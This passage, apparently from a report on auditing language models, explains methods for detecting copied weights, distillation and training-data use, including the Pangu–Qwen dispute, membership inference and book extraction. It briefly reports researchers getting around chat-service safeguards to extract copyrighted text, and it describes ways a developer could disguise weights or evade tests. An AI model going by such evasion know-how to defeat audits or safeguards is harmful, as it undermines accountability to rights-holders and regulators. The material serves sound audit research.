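A similar accusation from July 2025 is harder to dismiss. Huawei released the weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, and a group calling itself HonestAGI then published *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025). The paper accuses Huawei of building Pangu from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B by "upcycling". This means copying parts of an ordinary model several times to make the experts of a larger one, then training the result further.

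Yoon and colleagues looked at attention, the part of each layer that determines how much each token draws on the others. For every layer, they computed the standard deviation of the weights in each of the four attention matrices, called query, key, value and output. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. They rescaled each curve to mean 0 and variance 1, then correlated the curves of different models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen were 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927.

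The method subtracts the means, which avoids the mistake in the Solar analysis. Yoon and colleagues tried it on models known to be derived from others. One was Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen model, and its curves stayed close to that model's.

The controls are much weaker. The comparison covers 12 models, most from the Qwen and Llama families. Most correlations fell between 0.3 and 0.7, but some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, not far below Pangu's score. The 12 models form only 66 pairs, too few to estimate how often unrelated models would score above 0.9. The method also reduces billions of weights to one number per matrix per layer, and unrelated models could share broad trends from early to late layers.

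In *AWM*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) later measured the method's error rates on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method detected 75% of the related pairs, including eight of the ten upcycled ones. A test like this can justify an inquiry, but the accusation included "potential fabrication in technical reporting", which needs more evidence.

Huawei denied the accusation, and The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports the company's statement that it trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips and did not continue the training of another provider's model. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) reports that in the statement, dated 5 July, Huawei acknowledged that Pangu's software includes open-source code from other language models, used under licence. This admission concerns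 code, which a developer can reuse without reusing any weights. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, which shows little about whether it was right.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined Pangu with a different method, GhostSpec. In each layer, GhostSpec multiplies the query matrix by the key matrix, and the value matrix by the output matrix. It then computes the singular values of each product, which measure how strongly the product stretches its inputs in each of its main directions. It matches the layers of the two models as well as it can and converts the difference between their singular values into a similarity score from 0 to 1. Pangu scored 0.93 against Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.87 for Alibaba's own programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

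But in the same comparison, Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies, scored 0.78. Wang and colleagues call Pangu's similarity to Yi-1.5-9B, another unrelated model, negligible, although their chart shows 0.35. They conclude that a link between Pangu and Qwen is possible but needs further evidence.

Two methods identified the same parent model, but both summarise the attention weights, so they could share an error. Early checkpoints would be more informative, because an upcycled model resembles its parent most at the start of its new training. Neither news report mentions Huawei offering any.

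### Comparing weights that someone has disguised

A motivated developer can rearrange a copied model's weights so that they look different but do the same thing. Zeng and colleagues worked out which rearrangements are possible in a standard language model, on the assumption that the developer leaves the attention calculation unchanged. If W is a query or key matrix of the original, the copy's matrix must have the form

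W′ = (1/c) × U W P D + E

P reorders the coordinates and D flips the signs of some of them. U is a rotation that leaves the attention calculation unchanged, and c is a constant. E contains whatever later training added.

Their test, AWM, undoes these changes in three steps.

1. It takes the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies and compares the lists of numbers (embeddings) that represent them. It pairs each coordinate in one model with one in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. This reveals the new order and the flipped signs.
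2. It applies the same reordering and sign flips to the query and key matrices of the suspected parent.
3. It compares the matrices, layer by layer, with a similarity measure called CKA, which rotation and rescaling do not affect, and averages the results.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) shows that the usual CKA formula has a bias much like the one in the cosine. With 200 samples of 8,192 numbers each, it can give unrelated data a score of 0.976. AWM uses a corrected version. An earlier test, REEF, applies CKA to a model's internal activity on 200 sample texts, and Zeng and colleagues found that it gave some unrelated pairs scores above 0.95. Sionic AI's follow-up had recommended REEF as a more robust way to settle the Solar question.

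AWM separated all 60 related pairs from all 90 unrelated ones. The unrelated pairs scored at most 1.5 out of 100, while 16 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 all scored above 96. AWM also identified Qwen2.5-Coder as related to its base model, even after continued training on 5.5 trillion tokens. On the same pairs, at a 1% false positive rate, REEF detected 30% of the related models, and HuRef, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, detected 87%. AWM runs in under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

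These results are very good, but with zero false alarms in 90 pairs, the true false positive rate could still be about 3%. The pairs also overlap, since they come from only 20 models. AWM came closest to missing a 1-billion-weight model cut down from Llama 3 8B, which scored 12 standard deviations from the average unrelated pair. Every other related model scored more than 100 away. The 60 derivatives are ordinary published models, so they show how AWM performs after heavy further training but are weaker evidence of how it performs against deliberate disguise.

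GhostSpec resists disguise by using matrix products whose singular values should stay the same when someone reorders or rescales the weights. On 55 pairs of models, it achieved an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means that a test caught every related pair and flagged no unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on those same 55 pairs, so GhostSpec will probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

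They also tried to disguise a model's origin themselves, as a motivated developer might. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model, rewarding it for moving its singular values away from the original's, and had difficulty moving them far without making the model worse. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one attempt on one small model, and a company that wanted to hide the origin of a flagship product could spend far more.

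### A test with an exact false positive rate

AWM and GhostSpec give scores, so someone has to choose the score above which two models count as related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the models were unrelated.

The calculation relies on the order of units within a layer being arbitrary. Random starting weights and standard training methods treat all units in a layer alike, so every ordering was equally likely. Zhu and colleagues pair each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, one to one, and check whether paired units tend to be in the same position. The pairing is a random shuffle if the models are unrelated, whereas each unit in a copy pairs with the unit in the same position in the original. They convert the agreement in each layer into a p-value and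 combine the p-values across layers.

The p-value is exact whatever data the developers used and however the second developer trained its model, as long as the first trained in the ordinary way. In tests on 21 models with the same design, which formed 69 related and 141 unrelated pairs, every related pair had a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could handle. One of these related pairs included a mathematics model that its developers had built by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens.

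P-values this small are useful when a verifier doesn't know which model to suspect as the parent. Comparing Tern-7B with 1,000 public models using a test with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about ten as parents. With p-values, the verifier can correct for the 1,000 comparisons by multiplying the smallest p-value by 1,000. This raises 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10⁻³⁰⁵, which is still overwhelming evidence.

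A motivated developer can defeat this version in minutes by shuffling the units before release, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second version. Many models have two matrices that feed the same units, and a developer who reorders one must reorder the other in the same way or the model breaks. The second version matches the two models' units separately for each matrix and checks whether the two matchings agree. It works on shuffled models and on models of different designs. Its p-values are no longer exact, though they behaved as p-values should on the 141 unrelated model pairs.

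The researchers tried to fool the test by taking Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replacing one block of weights with a new block twice as wide, which they trained from random weights to imitate the old one. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test detected the copying every time. It hasn't been tried on a model with many blocks replaced at once, which would cost more to make, but not absurdly more.

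The test can also show where individual layers came from. It identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta kept when making the smaller Llama 3.2 models. It can't determine which of two models came first, or whether both descend from a third, so a verifier needs release dates and other records to identify the parent.

### Testing without the weights

If Tern-7B were available only through a chat service, none of these comparisons would work. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs only the model's replies and the suspected parent's training data in its original order.

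Models assign slightly higher probabilities to text from late in training than to text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their data, so each text's position in the parent model's training is random. The verifier measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each of thousands of these texts and correlates the probabilities with the texts' positions. An independent model would show a correlation only by chance, even if it trained on the same texts, because its training didn't depend on the parent's shuffle.

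The correlations are tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of 0.01 is about one standard error from zero over 10,000 texts, which could easily be chance, but ten standard errors over a million. The test also subtracts the scores of an unrelated model to correct for texts that are easy for any model to predict, which cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold.

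The test gave p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers publish their training data. In the three weakest cases, further training had badly damaged the model, raising its loss on the kind of text it was originally trained on from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. The test can work even when the service returns only text, because the verifier can estimate the probabilities from the replies.

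The test also exposed an error in a real record. According to its documentation, the popular research model pythia-2.8b-deduped trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset. But the model's probabilities follow the order of the data in the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). A mix-up between the two similarly named datasets would explain the error, and nothing suggests deceit.

Further training weakens the signal but does not quickly erase it. The test could still detect the order of one OLMo model's first pass through its data after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, but it needed 256 million tokens of queries. A motivated developer could make the test impractical by limiting queries or training the service to refuse prompts that look like random web text.

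The greater obstacle is that few developers publish their training data, let alone its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose only part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles. A dishonest accuser, however, could query the suspect model and then invent an order that fits the results. The developer could rule this out by publishing a hash of the order before the suspect model is released.

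### Distillation

A developer can also reproduce much of a model's ability without copying any of its weights. In *distillation*, the developer has one model (the teacher) produce large amounts of text and trains another (the student) on it. The student can start from random weights, so its units don't match the teacher's by position. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a pair as independent. AWM and GhostSpec also test for inherited weights, so a clean result from either is not evidence against distillation.

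Whether a distilled model counts as "trained from scratch" depends on whose definition applies. KoreaTechDesk reports that the Korean ministry's rule excludes models that reuse pre-trained weights "or distributions", but it is unclear whether that covers text written by another model. Upstage trained Solar on about 20 trillion tokens, including 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data that it produced partly with machine learning models. Solar could still have started from random weights, and comparing its weights with GLM's could not reveal which models wrote the synthetic text.

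Similar answers are weak evidence that one model was built from another. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant. Zhu and colleagues report, for example, that Llama 2's predictions are closer to those of the original Llama, which Meta trained separately, than to those of CodeLlama, which Meta built from Llama 2. A model trained on another model's outputs may also repeat that model's name or stock phrases, but a model could pick these up from chatbot text on the public web, and a motivated developer would filter them out.

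Better evidence has to come from records. The teacher's developer can search its logs for accounts that sent unusually large numbers of systematic queries, but this shows only that someone collected the answers, not what they did with them. If a court or regulator can obtain the student's training data, it can look for the teacher's text directly. Kuditipudi and colleagues have a version of their test that checks whether a piece of text came from a particular model. The teacher's developer retrains the last part of its model on reshuffled data and checks whether the text fits the original better than the retrained copies. On a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of about 0.001, but a quarter of the trials gave values above 0.06. A collection of millions of documents would provide far more text to test.

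Without such access, the verifier can at least ask the developer which models generated any synthetic training text, and under what terms of use. California's list of topics covers only whether the developer used synthetic data, so a company can answer truthfully without naming the model that generated the data.

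## Testing whether a particular text was in the training data

Suppose Tern-7B's model card lists "licensed books" among its training data, and a novelist who has never licensed a book to an AI company suspects that one of their novels was also used. To check this without access to the training data, the novelist would need *membership inference*, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a particular item was in its training data. Items that were in the data are called members, and all others are non-members.

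### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it trains on, so the simplest test computes the loss on the disputed text and classifies it as training data if the loss falls below a threshold. But as *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) explains, the loss also depends on how easy the text is to predict, so a single threshold can't distinguish an easy text that wasn't in the training data from a hard one that was.

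A verifier can correct for how hard a text is to predict with little computation. The options are to divide the loss by the text's compressed size, subtract another model's loss on the same text, compare the loss with that on slightly altered versions, or average over only the least likely tokens.

A much better correction is to find out what the loss would be with and without training on the text. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test that does this, called the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). Its strongest form has four steps.

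1. The tester assembles a pool of texts like the developer's, including the disputed one.
2. The tester trains many reference models in the same way as the target model, each on a random half of the pool. About half of them will have seen the disputed text.
3. The tester computes every reference model's loss on the text, then fits one bell curve to the losses of the models that saw it and another to the losses of the models that didn't.
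4. The tester computes the target model's loss on the text and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

likelihood ratio = p(loss | trained with the text) / p(loss | trained without it)

Suppose models trained on the novel have an average loss of 2.00 on it, models not trained on it average 2.20, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.10. If Tern-7B's loss is 1.95, the ratio is about 20, which is fairly strong evidence that the novel was in the data. But if the second average is 2.02, the same loss gives a ratio of about 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

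The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that no test based on the same loss has more power than LiRA at a given false positive rate, provided the fitted curves match the losses. Carlini and colleagues also argued that researchers should report power at false positive rates of 0.1% or less, because a test can do well on average without confidently identifying any member of the training data. At such rates, LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier tests. However, it typically needs dozens of reference models, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) still describes retraining as the main obstacle to using such tests routinely.

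### Why large language models give weak signals

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the plain loss threshold and the four corrections that need little computing on the Pythia models. These models suited the test because they were trained on the Pile, whose developers had set aside a test portion that the models never saw. The researchers measured average performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

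No test reached 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code from GitHub. At a false positive rate of 1%, power stayed below 3% outside GitHub. On Wikipedia articles, the tests detected between 0.6% and 1.0% of the members for the largest model, which is no better than flagging articles at random. Power on GitHub code reached 23%, but Duan and colleagues suspect this happened because they had removed held-out files that overlapped heavily with the training data, which probably left unusual files behind.

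The researchers give two reasons for the weak results. Developers usually train a large model on each text only about once, among billions or trillions of tokens, so a single text changes the model very little. Texts also overlap. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles appeared somewhere in the training data, as did 41% of those in held-out medical papers. A model can therefore have trained on many of the phrases in a text without having trained on the text itself.

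Conversely, the tests can miss a text that somebody has reworded. Duan and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase members and set the threshold so that the test flagged 10% of real non-members. At that threshold, it flagged at most 1.7% of the paraphrases. A developer that paraphrased a novel before training on it would probably escape detection if a verifier tested the original. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrase can preserve sensitive information without matching the training text, so it is unclear whether it should count as a member.

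Duan and colleagues had not trained reference models, so a stronger test might still have worked. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) largely answered this question in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per test. For models trained once on an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. These scores are clearly better than guessing, but poor for a test with advantages that no outsider has.

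A text is much easier to detect if a developer trained on it many times rather than once. In one experiment, training a model repeatedly on only about 500,000 texts raised the AUC from 0.60 after one pass to 0.86 after two and almost 1 after 13.

LiRA can identify few texts with confidence, which its average results don't show. In one experiment, Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the likeliest members. Of these, 713 were members and 287 were not. The pool held about 7 million members and as many non-members, so LiRA's power was roughly 0.01% at a false positive rate of 0.004%. LiRA could also flag a text in one model that had trained on it and miss the same text in another model that had too.

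The largest of these models had 1 billion weights, so applying the results to commercial models is an extrapolation. It isn't obvious whether commercial models would leak more or less, because larger models leaked more when the amount of training data stayed fixed, but not consistently when the data grew with the model.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that earlier work had overstated LiRA's effectiveness. When developers take ordinary precautions against overfitting and members are a small share of the candidates, a much smaller proportion of the flagged items are members. LiRA's ranking of items was still informative, and the study recommends using it for ranking rather than for identifying a few definite members.

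### Benchmarks that measured dates

Several papers had nevertheless reported AUCs of around 0.8 on large language models. The researchers needed both members and non-members, but as outsiders they rarely had a true held-out set. Many therefore used old texts as members and texts from after the model's cutoff date as non-members. In WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, the members are Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 onwards.

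Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that one can sort these texts without a model. For WikiMIA, they trained a simple classifier on which words appeared in each text. It had no access to any language model, so it could not have detected membership, yet it easily outperformed the best published test. The same happened on all eight benchmarks they examined, including these five:

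| Benchmark | False positive rate | Power, best published test | Power, without querying a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia events) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Research papers, all earlier ones against the month after the cutoff | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research papers, the month before the cutoff against the month after | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

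This means we can't tell from the published tests' scores on these benchmarks whether they detect membership. Duan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a single model. When they replaced non-member Wikipedia articles from the same period as the members with articles from August 2023 or later, the AUC of their best test rose from 0.58 to 0.80, although the model and the kind of members stayed the same. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found similar flaws in six datasets that more than ten papers had used. A verifier who sees a high accuracy figure for a membership test should first check where the non-members came from.

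### Why a membership test cannot prove use

Better benchmarks would help researchers compare tests but would not give the novelist proof. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that no existing or future membership test can prove to a third party that a commercial model was trained on an arbitrary text.

To convince a judge, an accuser has to show that the test would be unlikely to flag the text if the developer had not used it. Write x for the text and D for everything the developer collected. The accuser must show that this number is small:

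false positive rate = Pr[the test flags x | the developer trained the model on D without x]

The probability is taken over the randomness of training, so computing it requires models trained the same way on the same data, but without x. The accuser doesn't know what is in D and usually doesn't know the training procedure either. Even if the accuser knew both, retraining a large model many times would cost far too much. Researchers have tried three substitutes for these models, and Zhang and colleagues reject all of them.

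An accuser can try to estimate the test's false positive rate by running it on texts written after the model's cutoff date and counting how often it flags them. This has the same time shift as the flawed benchmarks. A more basic problem is that it measures how one model treats many other texts, whereas the false positive rate for the disputed text x is the share of models trained without x that would flag it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that, by chance, half of all models trained without x have a loss of 0 on it and half have a loss of 1, while every other unseen text has a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would never flag the other texts, so its false positive rate would appear to be zero even though the rate for x is 50%.

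**Texts from either side of the cutoff date.** The time shift is much smaller if the accuser compares texts from just before the cutoff with texts from just after it. But this tests only texts from those few weeks, so it can't show whether a novel from 2015 was in the training data. The published cutoff date may also be wrong, and some developers add data from after it. The test may also have little power, because a developer with a February cutoff may have last collected from a particular website a year earlier. None of that site's February texts would then be in the training data, even if the developer had used all the older ones.

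**Unpublished drafts.** Pratyush Maini and other researchers proposed comparing a published text with earlier drafts that the author kept private. If a model assigns a higher probability to the published version, it was supposedly trained on that version. But a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and that alone may make it more probable. Publication also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary history in which J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list and was just as likely to pick "Leo Osborne". Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from its training data, the model would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because it trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would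 require replacing the name and everything it influenced across the web, then retraining the model.

Some authors sued OpenAI partly because ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from a book's Wikipedia page.

The developer can also challenge a positive result. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe a trial in which an auditor flags certain items as training data and the developer responds by finding or generating very similar items that were certainly not in the data. The auditor's test tends to flag those too. In their experiments, the false positive rate on these similar items was up to several thousand times the rate on the whole dataset. They conclude that a membership test may help an investigator decide where to look but should not be the sole basis for a case.

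Zhang and colleagues' remedies include planting a random string, or canary, in a text before publication, but that does not help authors whose books are already out.

### What the tests can do with retraining or real held-out data

The impossibility argument applies to outsiders testing a finished commercial model, but Zhang and colleagues accept that it doesn't apply when somebody can produce the missing comparison.

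An auditor who can retrain the model without the disputed text can measure the false positive rate directly. If none of n retrained models produces a false positive, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so showing that it is below 1% takes around 300 models. LiRA needs fewer because it assumes a bell curve, but the result then depends on how well the curve fits at its extremes. Retraining Tern-7B hundreds of times is not feasible, but fine-tuning may take only hours. Fine-tuning data should also leave the strongest signal, since developers train on it last and often go through it several times.

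An auditor can avoid retraining by comparing the disputed text with texts that the developer withheld from training at random, one of the sound designs that Meeus and colleagues recommend. Suppose the developer drew texts from one publisher's catalogue and randomly withheld 999 of them. The auditor scores these and the disputed text by how likely each is to have been in the training data. If the disputed text had also been withheld at random, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its chance of being in the top ten would be 10/1,000, or 1%. The test works only if chance alone decided which texts were withheld. If the developer withheld the obscure books, a famous one could reach the top ten without having been in the training data.

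The test also relies on the developer's honesty. A developer could train on the texts it claims to have withheld, which would make them hard to distinguish from other texts in the training data. An auditor can make this more difficult by choosing the texts before training begins, but still has to check that the developer left them out.

A held-out set from another model is a poor substitute for one from the model being tested. Duan and colleagues could measure false positives on Pythia because its training data is public, but a low rate on Pythia is weak evidence of a low rate on a commercial model trained on different data.

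### Recovering the text itself

Evidence is much stronger if the model reproduces the text word for word. Zhang and colleagues count this as a membership test too, but one that avoids retraining, because a model that never saw a long, unpredictable passage would almost never produce it by chance. They give a rough bound, on the assumption that all plausible outputs are about equally likely:

false positive rate ≲ number of prompts tried / number of plausible outputs

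If each token in a 50-token passage could plausibly have been any of ten, there are 10⁵⁰ possible passages, and someone who tried a million prompts would have about a 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of getting the right one by luck. The passage should therefore be long (50 tokens, or two or three sentences, is a common minimum). It should also be hard to guess, because a model can continue "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" whether or not that particular text was in its training data. The prompt should be short or unrelated to the passage, so that the model can't copy the answer from it.

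Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models with published weights. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one about every ten characters. For each passage, they gave the model the first 50 tokens and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to the next 50:

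p = p(token 51) × p(token 52) × … × p(token 100)

They counted a passage as recoverable if p was at least 0.1%, which means that someone who sent the first half 1,000 times would expect to get the exact second half back about once. This is stricter than it sounds, because the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average to reach it. At 80% per token, p would be about 0.001%.

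Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. It generated an almost perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book from just the opening words of the first chapter.

Chat services are harder to test because their developers train them to refuse such requests and may filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four of them in August and September 2025. In single runs, they recovered the following shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in long, nearly exact stretches:

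| Model | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The researchers had to get around safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1 but not on the other two models. They used different settings for each model, so the figures are not a fair basis for ranking the models by how much they memorised. Although they started from books that Llama was known to have memorised, most of their other runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

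Recovering a book proves that its text was in the training data, but not how it got there. The developer may have downloaded a pirated collection, or its web crawler may have picked up a copy a fan had posted. A few famous sentences could come from a page of quotations. Recovering the book would refute a claim that the data contained none of it, but wouldn't by itself refute a claim that the developer never used a particular pirate library.

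Failure to recover a text is very weak evidence that it wasn't used. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly placed in its top 1,000. None was practical to recover, since even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The novelist's chances of recovering the book are probably poor unless it is famous enough for many copies to be online.

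### Filters, deduplication and privacy protection

Developers can weaken all these tests, and often do for good reasons. Output filters and refusals stop a chat service from printing long copyrighted passages. They don't remove anything from the weights, so a verifier with access to the weights can still compute the probabilities as Cooper and colleagues did.

Deduplication removes repeated copies from the training data, so the model trains on each text less often. Duan and colleagues found that their tests did worse on Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. Hayes and colleagues saw almost no change in LiRA's average performance (an AUC of 0.680 instead of 0.683), but their procedure had removed only about 4% of the texts.

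Differential privacy, the strictest form of privacy-protecting training, limits how much any one text can change the model and adds random noise during training. Leaving aside a small correction term, this limits the power of any membership test to at most e^ε times its false positive rate, where ε is a number the developer sets and a lower ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, a test with a false positive rate of 1% can have a power of at most 2.7%. The guarantee usually covers a single training item, so it is weaker for a novel that the developer split into hundreds of items or collected in many copies.

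## Testing whether a whole dataset was used

*Dataset inference* combines weak signals from many items in a collection to judge whether a developer used the whole collection. A signal that is barely better than guessing on one item can be informative when averaged over a thousand. A publisher that suspects Tern-7B's developer of training on its entire catalogue is therefore better placed to test this than a novelist with one disputed text. The verifier compares the suspect collection with a held-out collection of similar items that the developer certainly did not use.

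### From image classifiers to language models

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) introduced the method to catch people who had copied an image classifier or its private training data. A classifier divides all possible images into one region per label, and training tends to push the training images away from the borders. The owner estimates an image's distance from the nearest border by adding random noise until the model changes its answer, then checks whether the private training images are on average further from the borders than public images.

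In a simplified mathematical example with 50,000 training images, a test on a single image was right about 53% of the time, while a test on the average across images was almost never wrong. In experiments with two standard sets of small photographs, ten images were usually enough to give a p-value of about 0.01 or lower for copied models. Independently trained models gave p-values of 0.55 or more.

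But there were few of these independent models. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, trained models on different images from the same source, with no overlap, and the test classified them as stolen with high confidence.

Language models don't sort text into labelled regions, so *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) replaces the distances with the membership scores used for single texts. The procedure has four steps.

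1. The author or publisher supplies the suspect collection and a private held-out collection from the same source. The verifier splits each into a part A and a part B.
2. The verifier computes 52 membership scores for every item in the two A parts.
3. The verifier fits a linear model that predicts from these scores which collection an item came from. The fit gives more weight to the scores that work on this kind of text.
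4. The verifier applies the same weights to the B parts and runs a t-test, which checks whether the suspect items look more like training data on average than chance would explain.

The third step is needed because no single score worked on every kind of text. For example, a score that measures how the loss changes when synonyms replace some words did well on philosophy papers but did worse than guessing on medical abstracts. The split is needed because, out of 52 scores, a few will separate the A parts by luck.

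Maini and colleagues tried this on the Pythia models and 20 parts of the Pile, for which they had genuine held-out text. With 1,000 items, the p-value was below their threshold of 0.1 for every part, and often around 10⁻³⁰. About 100 items were enough for more than half of the parts. The test worked better on larger models and worse on models trained on deduplicated data. They got no false positives when they compared two sets of held-out text with each other, but 20 clean results are compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 14%.

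The threshold of 0.1 looks lax, but they repeated each test with ten random splits and combined the p-values cautiously:

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₁₀)

Ten p-values of 0.05, for example, combine to 0.40.

### How weak signals add up

Suppose the combined score separates members from non-members with an AUC of 0.53. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is

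d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.53) ≈ 0.106

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With n items in each collection, the expected gap in standard errors is

z = d × √(n/2)

| Items in each collection | z | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Tests with a stronger signal need far fewer items. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 membership tests on the OLMo 2 models, and the best had an AUC of 0.68. At that AUC, 26 items in each collection would give the same p-value as 1,000 items at an AUC of 0.53. Curated mathematics was far easier to detect than other kinds of data.

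The formula assumes that the items are independent. Passages from one book share characters, vocabulary and subject, so 1,000 passages from ten books contain much less information than 1,000 passages from 1,000 books. A verifier who ignores this will get a p-value that is too small.

### A difference in style gives the same p-value

The formula has no term for training, so other differences between the collections can produce the same result. Suppose Tern-7B never trained on the publisher's books, but the suspect books are easier to predict than the held-out ones by the same 0.106 standard deviations. The expected z is again 2.4, with a p-value of 0.009. If the publisher tests 10,000 passages instead of 1,000, the p-value falls to 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the false accusation looks certain. Testing more passages reduces random error but does not remove a systematic difference between the collections.

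The effect of such differences can be far larger than the signal. Shi and colleagues found that mismatched collections changed the AUC of some tests by up to 0.42, which is 14 times the gap between 0.53 and the 0.5 expected from guessing.

They can also be very hard to detect. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model on 450 of 1,400 shuffled posts by one blogger, then compared two groups of the remaining posts, which the model had not seen. A classifier trained to distinguish the groups by text alone did only slightly better than guessing (AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59). Dataset inference nevertheless indicated in all five trials that the model had trained on one of the groups (p-values of 0.002 or less). Each post has its own topic, and the trials used between five and 25 passages per post, so the passages were far from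 independent.

Makers of test questions usually publish a training split and a test split, but using these as the suspect and held-out collections can produce false positives. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) used them to check three sizes of OLMo 2 on three question sets. The method flagged the training split in all nine cases, but OLMo 2 had trained on only one of the three sets, so six results were false positives. The method seems to have detected differences between the splits, such as difficulty or style, rather than training.

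### Who has matching held-out data

Maini and colleagues set three conditions for a valid test. The two collections must come from the same distribution, the held-out one must have stayed private, and the verifier must have access to the model's loss.

Few authors meet the first two conditions. They publish most of what they finish, and what they leave unpublished is often different from the rest or worse. Maini and colleagues suggested using earlier drafts, but these also face the objection that publishing a text changes what other people write. A newspaper could do better by choosing articles at random and never publishing them. This would remove differences in style, but other websites would still quote only the published articles. The developer is best placed to run the test because it can withhold random items from training, but the verifier then has to trust the developer, as with single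 texts.

Zhao and colleagues warn that a dishonest accuser could also deliberately choose a mismatched held-out collection. A useful control is to run the same test on a capable model that another developer released before the suspect collection existed. If the test is also positive for that model, the collections differ in some way unrelated to training. A negative result is reassuring but doesn't prove that the collections match, since two models can respond differently to the same difference in style.

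### Making held-out text artificially

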